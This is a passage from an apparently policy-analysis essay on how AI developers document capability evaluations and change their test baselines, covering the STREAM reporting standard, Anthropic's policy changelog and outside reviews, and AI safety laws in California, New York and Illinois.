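| Test conditions | Results under important variations, such as different tools or safeguards, or an explanation of why there are none |
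| Human baseline | The people's number, qualifications and recruitment, their time, tools and incentives, their scores with a margin of error, and any differences from the model's test |
| No human baseline | Why one was not feasible or informative, and a justified alternative with its main uncertainties |
| Conclusion | Which results would have changed it, and whether the developer registered them in advance |

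McCaslin and colleagues accept leaving out a human baseline mainly when it would be too expensive, illegal or unsafe, or when it would not be informative, for instance because earlier models already score far above experts. A developer may then compare its model with another model. But they warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which comparing each new model with ever more capable ones hides how capable it is in absolute terms. A rolling baseline allows this drift. McCaslin and colleagues consider human performance a more stable reference than the latest models' scores.

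All the information has to be in the model report, even if someone else has already published it. The developer can still get credit for sensitive details by giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report what it has seen. If that body kept its copy, an auditor could use it to check whether the developer had later altered its test.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can satisfy every criterion and still run a poor test. None of the 28 criteria requires developers to state what has changed since their previous report. An auditor would have to compare the two reports to find changes, and could do so only if both were complete.

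Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria, but individual tests were much less well documented. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. No report specified concretely which results would have changed its conclusions, so an outsider could not tell whether a company had changed its thresholds for those conclusions after testing.

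A case from the o3 report shows why test conditions matter to an auditor. On a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader of the report would have seen no progress between them. The test's designer, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. The difference between the models appeared only when they were rerun on that version, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out, so this was not a concealed change.

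The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. But the virology comparison was uneven, because the experts took the harder version of the test and Gemini took the easier one.

The sample was small, and all three reports came out before STREAM did. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose companies already among the most open about such tests, and thought reports were becoming more detailed.

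Later proposals would make successive reports easier to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would link a report's disclosures to data on the test runs and a description of the benchmark. According to the paper, no earlier reporting format had combined the three. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a group of government bodies published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, similarly asks evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and protocols, and the exact configuration of the system they tested.

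### Anthropic's changelog

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. Some of the entries explain changes to its references poorly:

| Version | Change to a reference | What the changelog offers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Removed the comparison with the online resources of 2023 | "Comprehensive rewrite", with a link to a separate summary |
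| 3.1 | Replaced the pace of 2018–2024 with the pace expected without AI | "Some substantive changes" to the research threshold |
| 3.3 | Probably added the AI models of 2023 as an example baseline | A revision "to better track the threat model of concern" |
| 3.4 | Added the fastest past pace as a second baseline | An explanation of why a constant or slowing pace would not count |

None of these entries names both the old reference and the new one. Anyone can find the changes by comparing the full texts, as long as the old versions stay available. Anthropic promises to keep past versions of its safety roadmap online, but for the policy itself it promises only to keep the current version online.

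The policy is clearer about approval. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But that officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The approval rule covers changes to the policy, not to the tests used to apply it, so the board might never review a new control group or task set.

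Since version 2.0, Anthropic has also not asked its board to approve tests in advance. It argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical, and that fixed tests could miss new risks or be overly cautious. These are good reasons to keep improving tests, but without an approved earlier test, an auditor has no obvious old reference to rerun.

The changelog does not record what the people who approved a change knew about the latest models. For example, version 3.4 added the second baseline to the automated research threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the date of the model assessment in Anthropic's August risk report. An auditor would want to know which estimates of the pace of progress the board had seen by then. Anthropic still announced in November that it had met the threshold, so any delay the change caused was short.

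### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic has committed to two kinds of outside review. In one, a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic says this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In the hypothetical case above, the reviewer could confirm that the board had approved the new control group, but would have no mandate to recalculate the result. Anthropic also does not promise to show the reviewer the old data.

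The other kind covers the substance of the company's risk reports. Reviewers receive a report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and whether the redactions are reasonable. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them.

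These reviewers are entitled to see the report but not the data behind it. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions, but does not promise them old control data or the chance to rerun a test. They can still recalculate results from the figures in the report, as METR did with the speed-up in the August report.

Anthropic's risk reports must cover changes to its safeguards since the last report, but the policy doesn't require them to cover changes to baselines or tests. Since version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic may also give different sections to different reviewers. This makes it easier to find experts for each subject, but one reviewer might see the new control group's results while another sees only the conclusion drawn from them.

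Another problem is that this review is compulsory only if Anthropic itself has concluded that a model crosses the automated research threshold. If a changed baseline kept a model below that threshold, it would also remove the obligation to have an outsider review the change. The trust can ask for a review at any time, which is the main protection against this.

### What the laws in California and New York cover

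The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define their thresholds. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish "the modified frontier AI framework and a justification for that modification within 30 days". The law does not define "material" or set any standard for the justification, so a company could comply by writing that its competitors use a more recent baseline.

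The duty applies to the framework, so it covers only the references written into it. If a developer promises safeguards in its framework for models that "significantly help" novices, it can change its control group without modifying the framework. It must still publish a summary of its risk assessment when it deploys the model, and it may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with the framework. Not mentioning the change might count as misleading, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

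These California provisions give outsiders no right to see the old data or rerun a comparison. A developer that redacts a published document must "retain the unredacted information for five years". This preserves only information that was in the original document, which may never have included raw results from a control group. Five years is also short for a baseline that a company intends to keep using.

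The law has its own baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", which in practice means a general-purpose AI model. Information from a new model is therefore excluded if a web page already provides it, but not if only a rival's chatbot does. This baseline still shifts as the web changes, and it is unclear whether a page written by an AI model counts. A developer that compares its model with currently available AI models may be using a more lenient baseline than the law's. An auditor could point this out just by comparing the developer's stated baseline with the law's definition.

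New York's RAISE Act also requires covered developers to publish and comply with a framework. According to DLA Piper (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar except for the audits in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) states that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. An auditor in New York would therefore need the developer's consent to see old data or repeat a test.

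According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, an earlier draft of the state's law would have required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law omitted this requirement.

If a company relied on the reference models in the EU's code of practice and changed the reference model with each release, an auditor would need the old results for the first reference model as well as those for the latest.

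### Illinois' audits from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) comes closest to giving an auditor what the procedure requires. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

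The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This could include old control data if the auditor needs them to check compliance. The law does not mention rerunning tests, and it is unclear whether "materials" includes a working model. An auditor could probably recalculate an uplift figure from a table of answers, but might not be able to run an old test on the new model.

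Developers may also require the review to take place on their premises and impose "restrictions on note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". Such rules are reasonable for security when the files concern weapons, but an auditor who cannot keep a copy has nothing to compare with next year's files, especially if the developer hires a different auditor in the meantime. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but no similar rule covers the data that the auditor examined.

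The bigger limitation is that the auditor checks compliance with the law, which requires, among other things, that the developer follow its own framework. In the hypothetical case, if the framework specified a control group without AI, the auditor would have to report the use of a different one if the deviation was material. If the developer had promised only to compare the model with "a suitable control group", the auditor could find that it had complied. The developer could also have changed the framework first and published a justification, since Illinois has the same rule on modifications as California.

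Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and a summary. The published version must describe the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers could at least find out whether the auditor had looked at old data. Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make them easier to compare from year to year.

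Evaluators who work inside a company could do more than an annual auditor, because they could record the references before each test and see when staff propose a change. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, but whether they can do this depends on their terms of access. To carry out the full procedure, they would need the archived control data, permission to run the new model on the old tests, and the right to publish both results even when the company prefers the new one.
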